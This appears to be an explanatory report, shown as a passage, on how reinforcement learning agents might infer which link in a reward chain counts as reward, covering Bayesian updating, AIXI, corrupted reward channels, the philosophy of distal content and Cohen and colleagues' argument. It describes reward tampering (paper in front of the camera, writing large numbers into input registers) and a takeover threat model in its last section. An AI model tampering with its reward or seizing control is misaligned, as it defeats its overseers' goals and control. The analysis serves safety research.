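# How reinforcement learning agents infer which physical signal counts as their reward

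## How reward reaches a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward is a number that the designers have built or trained the agent to maximise over time, and it stands for something they want, such as a won game or a satisfied customer. Someone or something has to judge that the customer is satisfied, and the judgement has to pass through equipment before it arrives as a number in the agent's memory. This sequence of physical events is the reward chain. An agent that learns a lot about its surroundings can form hypotheses about which event in the chain the number depends on.

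Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may reach a conclusion about its reward that its designers don't like. Suppose the designers send a large reward because something about the world pleases them, and leave the agent to find out what. The agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward itself, and according to the paper, no observation can refute this.

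### Actions, observations and rewards

In the *Introduction* to the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) single out two features of reinforcement learning. Nobody tells the agent which actions to take, so it has to try them, and an action may affect rewards that arrive much later.

At each time step, the agent acts, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. It gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Searching finds more cans than waiting does but drains the battery, so the action that brings the most reward now may lead to less reward later.

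The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that turns the history into the next action, or into a probability for each possible action. One policy is better than another if it leads to a higher expected sum of future rewards. When the run has no end, designers usually keep the sum finite by multiplying a reward *i* steps away by γ to the power *i*, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value.

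Which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the time horizon. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) describe a game where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. One agent always chooses at random. Another chooses the action with reward 0 for 100 steps, then the action with reward 1 until step 5,000, and chooses at random after that. The random agent does better over a short horizon and worse over a medium one, but in the long run the two are equally successful. Long horizons will matter later in this report because an agent that gives weight to distant rewards may benefit from giving up some early ones to gather information.

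### Why the goal comes as a number

Legg and Hutter wanted a framework that would fit any agent with any goal. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would assume too much of the agent, since this doesn't work even with a dog or a cat. They settled on an extra channel with "the simplest possible semantics", which carries a signal of how good the agent's current situation is.

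Michael Cohen, the first author of the 2022 paper, makes the same point in programming terms in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A program that selects actions can use its past actions and observations, but if someone also types in "make the world better", it is unclear where in the program that string should go. Cohen says he has seen no convincing proposal, though he does not claim that the problem is insoluble. Chatbots do follow written instructions, but developers trained them to do so partly by using numerical ratings of their answers.

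Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, review results that establish when this is true. The goal must be an ordering of outcomes that obeys five axioms, one of which requires that any two outcomes be comparable. No such signal can therefore capture the goal of a person who cannot rank happiness against justice. The difficulty about the reward chain remains even for goals that a single signal can express.

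In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward is part of what the agent perceives. Each perception pairs an observation with a reward, such as (warm, 1.0) or (roasting, 0.0), so the agent has to learn to predict rewards just as it learns to predict temperatures. Its goal never changes in the narrow sense that it always seeks more reward, but it has to discover its goal in the broad sense, which is whatever causes reward in its environment.

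Legg and Hutter were uneasy about treating reward as something the environment supplies, because reward for a particular agent is an interpretation that somebody or something puts on the state of the world, not a property of the world itself. They write that the most accurate picture would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system between them, but they folded the goal system into the environment for convenience. Sutton and Barto also place reward outside the agent. They grant that a robot or an animal presumably computes its rewards inside its own body, but they treat that computation as external because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This is a convention for setting up problems, and it does not protect the wiring of a real machine from interference by the agent.

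### A box, a camera and a wire

In Cohen's running example, the designers have a magic box whose screen shows a number from 0 to 1, giving how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. They don't have to worry about mistaken judges or badly chosen statistics, and only have to get the number to the agent. They point a camera at the box, run a program that recognises the digits in the image, and send the result down a wire to the agent's computer, where a memory cell stores it.

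Each link is a candidate for what "the reward" is:

| Link | The reward, if this link is what counts |
|---|---|
| The world | How good the world is |
| The box | The number on the screen |
| The camera | The number in the camera's image |
| The digit-reading program | The number that the program puts out |
| The wire | The number that the signal carries |
| The memory cell | The number in the cell |

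While the equipment works, all six are the same number at every step, so the agent's experience fits each of them equally well.

More realistic chains have the same form. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) imagines an agent whose designers want paperclips. A sensor counts the clips and sends the count to input registers in the agent's computer, and the reward function reads those registers. Holtman calls this agent an "input register value optimizer", which need not be a paperclip optimiser. It could raise the count by making more clips, by altering the sensor to send higher counts, or by writing high counts into the registers directly. If nothing caps the count, even a 1% chance of writing in an astronomically large number may give a higher expected reward than a lifetime of making clips. Holtman's first remedy is a cap, and the box's scale from 0 to 1 has the same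 effect as long as the agent's program accepts nothing above 1.

Wireheading is getting reward by taking control of its delivery instead of achieving what the designers meant to reward. Reward tampering is changing the process that computes or delivers reward, or the information fed into it.

Usage of the term "wireheading" varies. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) apply it mainly to interference with the program that computes the reward, or with its output, and they count it as one form of tampering. Their real-life example is a set of 1950s experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and kept pressing until they forgot to eat and sleep. In Cohen's example, rewriting the digit-reading program would be tampering with the reward function, and turning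 the camera towards a different screen would be tampering with its input. Everitt and colleagues do not count it as tampering when an agent merely exploits a badly chosen reward, as a can-collecting robot would if it emptied its bin to collect the same cans again, because the process that computes the reward is untouched. They also note that tampering can occur when an agent's rewards are computed in the same environment in which it acts.

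### Agents that weigh hypotheses

A chess program can start with the rules of chess, but, as Cohen remarks, nobody has a program for the real world. An agent that acts in the real world therefore has to learn what its actions do. The Bayesian agent is the cleanest theoretical model of such learning.

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of world-models and a prior, which gives each model a weight before any evidence. Each world-model is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to future observations and rewards for every course of action. After each step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. To choose an action, it calculates the expected future reward of each option under every model, averages these values by weight, and takes the option with the highest average.

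Suppose an agent has two models of the box, each with a weight of 0.5. Planting trees raises the number with probability 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second. The agent plants trees and the number rises. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the rise, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, then rescales the results to get new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent now expects a second planting to raise the number with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, up from 0.5. If both models had given the rise the same probability, the weights would not have changed.

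Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the 2022 paper, took this scheme to its limit. In Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he joined decision theory to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses all computable hypotheses at once. The resulting agent is AIXI, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its choice of action at step *k* in one line:

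$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In the formula, *U* is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and *q* is a program for it. Each *q* is a candidate world that takes in the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ and prints a sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r*. The last sum runs over all programs that print one given sequence, and each contributes 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. The early part of the sequence has already happened, so any program that would have printed a different past is excluded. AIXI learns only by this elimination, which is Bayesian updating for models that give every event a probability of one or zero. Hutter represents noisy worlds as mixtures of such models.

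The term in square brackets is the total reward from the present step *k* to the last step *m*. Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent will choose its later actions after seeing what the earlier ones led to. The "arg" at the front means the formula returns the best action rather than its value.

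The factor 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*) is the prior, and it favours short programs. Each extra bit halves a program's starting weight, so a program that is twenty bits longer starts with about a millionth of the weight. In support of this choice, Hutter cites Epicurus's maxim that one should discard no hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's that one should prefer the simplest. A program's length also depends on the computer *U*. Theorists often treat this as harmless because any universal computer can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed size, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) concede in *From AGI to ASI* that it may matter in practice. The choice of *U* could therefore affect the starting weights of rival accounts of reward, which depend on the length of the program each account needs.

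No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it. Hutter describes one approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues still regard AIXI as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence, but they acknowledge that it remains far from engineering.

AIXI also stands outside the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and never has to think about himself as an object in the game. A real agent is embedded, meaning that it is a physical part of the world it acts on, and its memory cell is made of the same stuff as the box and the camera. Hutter's formula includes the reward as an input but not the physical process that delivers it, so a camera or a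 wire can appear only inside the programs *q*, as part of a hypothesis about where the numbers come from.

### Planners, networks in training and networks in use

Cohen and colleagues' argument applies most directly to a planner, an agent that weighs explicit hypotheses as AIXI does. A planner takes the number in the memory cell as an input, so its history includes past rewards. Its world-models predict further rewards, and it chooses its actions based on those predictions. In principle, one could find out what such an agent believes about reward by looking up the weights it gives its models.

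In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and its contact with reward can be much less direct. In a common arrangement, a separate training program reads the memory cell. The network produces a move or a piece of text, and the training program obtains a reward for it and adjusts the network's weights (here the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, not degrees of belief) to make well-rewarded outputs more probable. The reward itself may never appear among the network's inputs. Any view the network has of what earns reward must then come from what it can observe of its task and from whatever the adjustments have built into it. Cohen expects that for some hard tasks, any successful policy would have to reason about what it needs to accomplish while it acts, even if it was produced by little more than random mutation and selection. Genewein and colleagues call it an open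 question how far models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning come to make such decisions implicitly, and whether these models represent reward at all is disputed.

Once a network is in use, it may receive no reward. Abel and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat learning as the search for a solution and let it stop when the agent has found one. Cohen points out that people cannot enter rewards as they use ChatGPT; the developers supplied those during training. If a network that receives no reward behaves as though it were being graded, that behavior comes from its training and its input. Such a network has no counterpart to the memory cell in the example, unless the developers later collect records of its use and train on them.

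## Why experience leaves the source of reward undetermined

A planner's only evidence about where its reward comes from is its history, and Bayes' rule determines how much it can learn from that. Take two world-models with prior weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Let *P*₁(*h*) and *P*₂(*h*) be the probabilities that the models give to the observations and rewards in the history *h*, given the actions that the agent took. After the history, the ratio of the weights is

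$$\frac{w_1(h)}{w_2(h)}=\frac{w_1}{w_2}\times\frac{P_1(h)}{P_2(h)}$$

Rescaling all the weights to sum to one divides the two models' weights by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. If the two models give the history the same probability, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio stays at its prior value, however long the history is.

The weights themselves can still change. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 0.4 on the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box, 0.2 on the hypothesis that it is the number in the camera's image, and 0.4 on the hypothesis that it follows the weather. If the history rules out the weather, the other two weights rise to about 0.67 and 0.33, but the odds between them are still 2 to 1. If one of these two hypotheses instead made the events of every step 10% more probable than the other did, the odds would change by a factor of almost 14,000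 in a hundred steps.

The two probabilities have to be equal only for the history that actually occurred. Models that agree about everything so far may disagree about what would follow an action the agent has never tried. If they agreed about every possible history under every course of action, no experiment could distinguish them. But an agent that wants only high numbers would not need to distinguish them, since the same actions would be best under both models.

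### One step at which the links differ

In the table below, four links of Cohen's chain have the same number for the first three steps. Before the fourth step, a sheet of paper with 0.90 printed on it slips in front of the camera.

| Step | Display | Camera image | Wire | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
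| 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Four hypotheses each equate reward with one column and otherwise make the same predictions. The first three steps leave the ratios of their weights unchanged. At step 4 the agent receives a reward of 0.90. The display hypothesis predicted 0.40, so its weight falls to zero, while the ratios among the other three stay the same. The agent can rule out the display hypothesis only if it has another way to find out what the display shows, such as a second camera that plays no part in its reward. Otherwise, it could suppose that the display had jumped to 0.90, and step 4 would not rule out any of the four hypotheses.

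Which hypotheses fail depends on where the chain breaks. If the digit-reading program misread a clear image, the mistake would refute the display and camera hypotheses but not the wire or memory-cell hypotheses. No break can refute the memory-cell hypothesis, because the agent's program treats the number in that cell as the reward. Cohen and colleagues call this kind of problem a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal". The hypothesis that the agent's designers were pleased by sending the reward cannot be refuted for a similar reason: whenever the agent has evidence of a reward, it also has evidence that somebody or something sent one.

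A realistic hypothesis would allow for faults. Suppose the display hypothesis gives the displayed number a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other hundred two-decimal values from 0 to 1. It then gives the reward at step 4 a probability of 0.0001, while a camera hypothesis with the same allowance gives it 0.99. This one step reduces the odds of the display hypothesis against the camera hypothesis by a factor of 9,900, but does not rule it out. The display hypothesis could avoid this loss by adding an exception, for instance that reward equals the displayed number except when paper covers the lens. The evidence does not count against the exception, but a prior that favours short programs gives the longer hypothesis a lower probability.

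In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen calls the display hypothesis the distal model, because the display is far from the agent's computation, and the camera hypothesis the proximal model. Asked where the reward actually comes from, he replies that one should call both models equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel. An agent can also cause a step like the fourth on purpose.

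### True and observed reward

The designers have a related problem, which concerns the gap between what they want and what reaches the agent. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give it a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state *s* has a true reward Ṙ(*s*), which represents what the designers intend and which the agent never sees directly. A corruption function *C* turns it into the observed reward, the number that the agent receives, and can do so differently in each state:

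$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Where the equipment works, *C* returns the true reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading, so *C* turns every true reward there into 1. In another, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high observed reward while it lost every race. Nothing had interfered with the game's scoring. The model covers badly chosen rewards as well as tampering, because all that matters is whether the observed reward differs from the true reward.

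Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows from the start which environment it is in. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it would have in any environment that it might face. Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and that the agent can rule out no true reward function and no corruption function in advance. For every policy π, starting state *s*₀ and number of steps *t*, it then holds that

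$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,s_0,t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,s_0,t)$$

where 𝓜 is the class of possible environments. The right-hand side is half the worst-case regret of the worst policy there is, so even the cleverest policy can do no better than halve it.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror, every state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption function reverses the flip, so the observed rewards are the same. The agent cannot tell the two apart and so acts the same way in both. Let *H* and *L* be the highest and lowest expected total true reward of any policy over *t* time steps in the original, and let *G* be this agent's expected total there. Its regret in the original is *H* − *G*. In the mirror, the agent's expected total is *t* − *G* and the best policy's is *t* − *L*, so the agent's regret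 is *G* − *L*. The two regrets add up to *H* − *L* whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Applying this to the environment with the largest *H* − *L* gives the theorem.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0.6 per step for baking cakes in the kitchen and 1 per step for standing in the shower.

| Place | Observed reward | True reward if nothing is corrupt | True reward in the mirror |
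|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the shower has a regret of 0 if nothing is corrupt and 40 in the mirror environment. If it bakes cakes throughout, its regret is 40 if nothing is corrupt and 0 in the mirror environment. If it divides its time equally between the two, its regret is 20 in either environment, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret for this pair.

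The display and camera hypotheses may predict different observed rewards at some later step, but the two hypotheses in a mirror pair never will, because their observed rewards match in every state. A planner that only maximizes observed reward doesn't need to distinguish between them. It goes to the shower in both cases, and the designers bear the loss.

Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because the observed reward has no connection with the true one if every corruption function is possible. They therefore add assumptions that make the agent's task easier. The agent knows that certain safe states are free of corruption and that at most *q* of the other, risky states are corrupt. It can travel from any state to any other and stay where it likes. High true rewards are also common. For example, at least half the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

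Under these assumptions, they compare a Bayesian agent that maximises expected observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. If *n* states may be corrupt, and *n* is at least two, both agents still have a worst-case long-run regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step in some classes of environment. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

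The first agent fails because it heads for the shower. The second fails because it visits every state and then settles on a favourite based on the observed rewards. The class contains another environment with the same observed rewards, in which the favourite has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Corruption in two states is enough to produce this. The proof needs a prior that leaves the agent with one clear favourite, as nearly all priors do. The theorem shows that such classes exist, not that the agent would fail in most environments. Even so, it shows that an agent that aims at the true reward and reasons correctly about corruption can still fail because it has the wrong data.

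### Evidence from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns what a state is worth only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, every reading the robot gets about the shower comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider what they call decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in one state can receive a reading about another. The robot could, for instance, ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

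The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In the table, each pair lists the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order, and a dash means the agent gets no reading.

| Kind of learning | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

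The decoupled agent gets the same pair of readings from both states. The pair could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, and the agent knows that at least one is not, so the pair must be correct. The ordinary agent gets one reading per state and can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both readings to be wrong.

The general theorem requires that the agent can reach every state from every other in a finite expected time, and that at most *q* of the risky states give false readings. The agent must also be able to learn each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* different states. If *q* is 3, for example, seven states are enough, because at most three can give false readings and the other four or more agree. Under these conditions, some exploration policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, and the regret per step of the agent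 that maximises expected true reward falls to zero in the long run.

The guarantee that learning takes finite time is weak because the bound on that time can be very large. The proof relies on an agent that wanders at random, and its bound is 4*D*|*A*|²ᴰ|*S*|³ steps, where *D* is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, |*A*| is the number of actions and |*S*| is the number of states. With a *D* of 10, four actions and 100 states, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. An agent that explored more sensibly would presumably need far fewer.

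The assumption about false readings matters more. It fits a sensor that fails in particular places, but if all states are corrupt in a consistent way, the agent cannot distinguish this from no corruption. If someone tapes a sheet of paper over the agent's only camera, its readings of every state will be wrong in the same way, and a majority vote among them will produce a wrong reading too.

The regret guarantee also covers only an agent built to pursue true reward. An agent built to maximise the number in its memory cell could learn from the same readings exactly what its designers want and still go back to the shower. To benefit from decoupled evidence, designers therefore need a different kind of agent, such as one that holds a distribution over possible goals.

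Where better evidence is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent optimise less hard. Their quantilising agent visits every state, randomly picks one whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stays there. In the easy environments described above, its long-run regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(*q*/|*S*|))². If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06, whereas the regret of the two Bayesian agents could be close to 1. The quantilising agent doesn't learn which states are corrupt, but it is unlikely to pick one of them.

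### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

The agent's problem is easy to confuse with that of an observer trying to infer an agent's rewards by watching it act. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a program observes a person's choices and infers a reward function that would explain them. The planner in Cohen's example, by contrast, already receives the rewards and has to work out what causes them.

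An observer can learn about a reward function only insofar as different reward functions call for different actions. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, is the standard case in which they don't. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state, and each move from *s* to *s*′ then earns a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

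$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Designers use such bonuses to speed up learning, for example by giving states near the goal a high potential so the agent gets a hint at each step. The bonuses leave the best policy unchanged because their discounted sum telescopes. The γΦ(*s*′) the agent gains on entering a state cancels against the Φ(*s*′) it loses on leaving, which is discounted by one more step. If the run ends in a state with zero potential, or if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

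Suppose a robot walks from a start to a door and then to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 at the start, 6 at the door and 0 at the goal. The step to the door gets a bonus of 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and the step to the goal gets a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6.

| Route | Discounted total without bonuses | Discounted total with bonuses |
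|---|---|---|
| Door, then goal | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Wait one step, then door and goal | 8.1 | 6.1 |

Both totals fall by 2, which is the potential of the start, and the direct route remains better by 0.9. Someone who watches a well-trained robot take this route cannot tell which set of rewards it learned from. Someone with the robot's own history could tell, because the first step to the door gives a reward of 0 in one set and 3.4 in the other.

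Shaping therefore changes the rewards but not the best behaviour. In the reward chain, the rewards so far are the same under both hypotheses, but the best behaviour may differ. The agent should improve the world if reward is the number on the display, but if reward is the number in the camera's image, putting a sheet of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera might be enough.

The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns what a person wants by watching them. In the second of two states, the agent always sees the person choose the action that tends to keep them there, yet the person leaves half the time. Perhaps the person likes the second state but can remain in it only half the time. Or perhaps the person is trying to leave, succeeds half the time, and the agent misperceives their actions whenever it is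 in that state. Both hypotheses predict exactly what the agent observes. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it will stay in the second state for good, which is the worst outcome if the person wanted to leave.

According to the paper, researchers disagreed in informal discussions about whether agents of this kind are vulnerable to corruption. Some held that an agent that uses its senses only as evidence has no motive to corrupt them. The example shows that the agent can still end up in a corrupt state by mistake. But Everitt and colleagues concede that the example had to be much more elaborate than one for ordinary reinforcement learning, so these agents may be less vulnerable.

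### The problem of distal content

Cohen took the words "distal" and "proximal" from a debate in the philosophy of mind. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. Light from a passing fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina, and cells in the frog's brain become active. Many philosophers want to explain in scientific terms what makes such brain activity about one thing and not another. If the activity is about whatever reliably causes it, then it seems to be about the pattern on the retina as much as the fly.

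Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, distinguishes two problems in deciding what a frog's visual signal represents. The vertical problem is choosing among descriptions of the same external object, such as "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing". The horizontal problem, also called the problem of distal content, is choosing between that object and the stimulation of the frog's retina. Reward raises both problems. An agent that has always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level faces the vertical problem, since either the coin or the location could be what earns reward. An agent faces the horizontal problem when its reward could depend on either a display or the camera that views it.

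The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Fred Dretske's 1986 example of marine bacteria that cannot live in oxygen. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but the magnets worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that when a creature has only one way to detect something, there is no principled basis for choosing between these interpretations.

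Dretske's answer requires an animal to have several ways of detecting the same thing. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which produces the same brain state. Since both produce it, the state isn't about the image alone or the sound alone. It could still be described as being about "this image or that sound", so Dretske adds that the animal must be able to learn new signs, such as a smell, which means that no fixed list of signals covers them all. Garson defends this answer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it controversial. It also seems to rule out error in creatures whose senses are innate.

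Designers could try something similar with reward by sending the box's number through two cameras, a microphone and a typed report. The display hypothesis would stay as simple, while a hypothesis about sensors would need a list of devices and a rule for when each one counts. Under a prior that favours short programs, each new route would lengthen that list and lower the sensor hypothesis's weight. But all the routes end in the same memory cell, and if the agent's picture of the world already includes its own computer, the hypothesis that reward is the number in that cell needs no list. In that case, Dretske's answer helps against hypotheses about the middle of the chain but does little against the one about the memory cell at the end.

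Schulte (2018) proposes a different solution in *Perceiving the World Outside*. As Garson explains it, the solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception stable while the sensory input varies. For example, a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you. Since many retinal patterns produce the same perception, Schulte takes the perception to be about its least disjunctive normal cause, meaning the one that needs the fewest "or"s to describe. Garson objects that this preference is ad hoc. The objection has less force for a Bayesian agent with a simplicity prior, which already penalises long lists of alternatives. Cohen's digit-reading program is a kind of constancy mechanism, because it gives the same output for bright and dim images of the same digits. But it responds in the same way to digits on a sheet of paper, so constancy lets the agent trace its reward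 from the pixels back to whatever is in front of the lens, but no further.

Other philosophers look at what natural selection favoured. Ruth Millikan argues that the frog's brain state represents food, because food had to be present for tongue-snapping to feed the frog's ancestors, and neither light nor retinal images nourish a frog. Paul Pietroski objected with an invented species, the kimu. They climb a hill every morning because they enjoy the sight of something red there, and they survive because their predators hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that red things cause in the kimu represents the absence of predators, even if no living kimu could recognise a predator. On Karen Neander's theory, that state represents red. It does not represent a retinal pattern, because evolution favoured responding to retinal patterns as a means of responding to objects, and not the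 other way round. Her theory also implies that the frog's state represents a small, dark, moving thing rather than food, because a frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value.

Philosophers haven't settled on any of these answers. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that newer information-based theories still place the content at the wrong distance.

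Millikan's and Neander's answers apply well to what the designers mean by a reward. The designers installed the camera to report on the box, so the number is supposed to be about the box. A planner could know all this and still have no evidence against the camera hypothesis, because it predicts the same rewards as the box hypothesis.

For a network shaped by training, these theories may even favour the near end of the chain, the number in the memory cell. A frog that responds to a retinal pattern with no fly behind it stays hungry, so selection depends on the fly. Reward training, however, reinforces an output when the number in the memory cell is high, whatever the number on the box. Millikan asks what had to be the case for a behaviour to succeed and persist, and here the answer seems to be a high number in the cell. If the cell always matched the box during training, the same outputs would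 have been favoured whichever of the two numbers counted as the reward.

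## The proximal and distal models of reward

An agent's past rewards may match both the number on the box and the number the camera records, but some of its future actions could make those numbers differ. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent has an incentive to intervene in the delivery of its own reward. In their argument, the agent tests which number counts as its reward, finds that it is the camera's, and tries to gain lasting control over what the camera records. The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in his interview with Hear This Idea. He thinks these make the argument useful in practice, because people who are unsure how advanced AI will turn out can ask whether each assumption will hold.

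### Two models and a sheet of paper

Let *d*ₜ be the number on the box at step *t*, *c*ₜ the number in the camera's image and *r*ₜ the reward. Cohen's distal model, μ-dist, and his proximal model, μ-prox, differ in one line:

$$\mu\text{-dist}:\ r_t=d_t\qquad\qquad\mu\text{-prox}:\ r_t=c_t$$

The two models make the same predictions about everything else, including how the agent's actions affect the box and the camera. For example, both imply that a sheet of paper in front of the lens changes the camera's image but does not affect the box.

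Cohen thinks that earlier writers on AI risk missed that both models are viable. An argument that starts with an agent already convinced of μ-prox leaves out how the agent came to believe it, and so leaves out the points at which designers could have prevented this.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation by two of the paper's authors, explains their argument to a general audience. In it, the agent decides between the two models by deliberately sliding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward matches the paper and not the box, just as when a sheet slips there by accident, and this refutes μ-dist.

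The equipment sends the agent whatever the camera sees, so the reward depends on the image even when the image doesn't match the box. The test therefore cannot count against μ-prox, whatever the agent puts in front of the lens. Cohen and colleagues describe the wider problem as one of telling a message apart from its referent, the thing the message is about, and their idealised agent can never do this.

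The agent has a reason to run the test only while it is unsure of the result. If it understood its own wiring, it could work out that the paper would change its reward, since light from the box could no longer reach the lens. To keep believing μ-dist, it would have to suppose that the reward depends on the box through some other route. Designers would therefore gain little by preventing such an agent from running the test.

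The table lists the six assumptions in Cohen's order.

| | Assumption | Contribution to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would | It thinks of both models |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It runs a test if the test is worth its cost |
| 3 | It does not start out overwhelmingly confident in μ-dist | It has something left to find out |
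| 4 | Experiments cost little | The test is worth its cost |
| 5 | With a rich enough set of actions, taking over the world is probably possible | The agent can secure the reward channel for good |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent probably beats a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win | People cannot stop it |

### Would the agent think of both models?

Cohen supports Assumption 1 with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do very well, the agent has to use its first few runs of each game to form and test hypotheses about what earns reward. It can then spend the remaining runs earning as much as possible. Fin, one of the podcast's hosts, remarks that a shiny, round yellow thing is probably a coin, and Cohen agrees that the agent's experience with video games will sometimes leave only one sensible hypothesis. In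 other games, the agent will have to experiment.

The example is not enough to support the argument, because its hypotheses are about things inside a game, whereas μ-prox is about the equipment that delivers the reward. The argument therefore also relies on the assumption that the agent forms hypotheses "at least as well as people". A person who wanted to know where the numbers on a screen came from would soon think of the camera, so such an agent should think of it too.

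Assumption 1 can fail for narrow tasks. Cohen accepts that a policy may do some of these well without reasoning about what it needs to accomplish. Some critics doubt that trained networks pursue reward at all. Cohen expects the assumption to hold for agents that act in the world at large, because their circumstances change and they have to keep learning new things to do.

### What a test is worth

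An agent that has thought of two models does not necessarily care which is true. The Conversation traces the underlying problem to the pathologist William Thompson, who asked in 1933 how to assign two untested treatments to a succession of patients so as to cure the most. A doctor who always gives the treatment that has done better so far may never discover that the other is superior. The general problem is hard, but the case of two models and one conclusive test takes only a few lines of algebra.

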